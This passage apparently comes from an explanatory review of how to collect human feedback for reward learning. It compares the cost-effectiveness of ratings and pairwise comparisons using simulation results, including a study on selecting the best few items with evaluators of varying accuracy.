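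Mixing ratings and comparisons helped in some simulations but not in others. With 100 items, equal costs for the two formats and items selected at random, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix recovered the true scores about equally well. A mix did better in a setting where errors on the best items counted far more than other errors, a few items were much better than the rest, and the program used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In the most striking case, where a comparison cost as much as eight ratings, either format alone reached a weighted correlation with the true scores of about 0.6, while a mix reached over 0.9. Any split that gave each format at least 10 percent of the budget worked about equally well.

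That case had a budget large enough to rate every item 1,000 times, far more ratings than a reward-learning project could collect for each clip. The comparisons-only version also picked its pairs at random, because it had no ratings to guide it. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing pairs well, which a program could also do with comparisons alone.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) provides a fairer test, because its program chooses questions adaptively whichever formats it may use. The task is to find the best few items in a group. Simulated evaluators either give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. The ratings are right 75 percent of the time on average, and the comparisons 85 percent. The budget equals the cost of four ratings per item.

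Their numbers show why ratings suit the early stage and comparisons suit the later one. Forty items make 780 possible pairs, and an early comparison may show only which of two hopeless items is worse. Giving each item one thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes much less effort and gives a rough idea of which ones are worth pursuing. Two strong items with true qualities of 5 and 6, where the average is 0, get a thumbs-up 94 and 97 percent of the time, so it would take about 830 ratings to separate them by two standard errors. In a direct comparison the better one wins 67 percent of the time, and 31 comparisons are enough. Even if each comparison takes as much effort as three ratings, comparing the two items takes almost 90 percent less effort than rating them.

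Goldberger and Rudi measure the shortfall, which is how much worse the chosen items are than the true best ones. With ratings alone, it was between 1.3 and 16 times as large as with both formats. Comparisons alone did about as well as the combination when a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When a comparison used as much as three, the shortfall grew by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone, but by only 43 to 88 percent with both formats. A simple rule that uses the first half of the budget for ratings and the rest for comparisons usually did somewhat worse than the full method, by up to 29 percent.

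The value of adding ratings therefore depends on how much longer comparisons take, and the human studies suggest that the difference is often small. When people trained robots with both formats, a comparison took about as long as 1.6 ratings. In the painting study, the ratio was about 1.3. Both ratios are below the one at which comparisons alone did just as well in the simulations. But Fageot and colleagues point out that most of the effort may go into reading or watching an item. If so, a project could ask people to quickly rate each clip they have just compared, with little extra effort.

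Simulated evaluators also lack many human faults, though Goldberger and Rudi tested some departures from their assumptions. When half the evaluators were stricter than expected and half more lenient, the shortfall changed by less than 7 percent. When the evaluators were more accurate than the program assumed, the shortfall was up to 74 percent larger than under the right assumption. Good items quickly collected several thumbs-up, so the program's estimates for them became overconfident, and it started comparing them early and rated too few of the other items. Goldberger and Rudi did not simulate evaluators whose ratings drift over a session or who share a taste for a confident style.

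A reward model also has to do more than identify the best few items. Concentrating comparisons on the best clips would suit a choice between finished agents, or between many responses to one prompt. But an agent at the start of training behaves mostly badly, so the reward model has to distinguish a shuffle from a fall before there are any clips of the agent sprinting.
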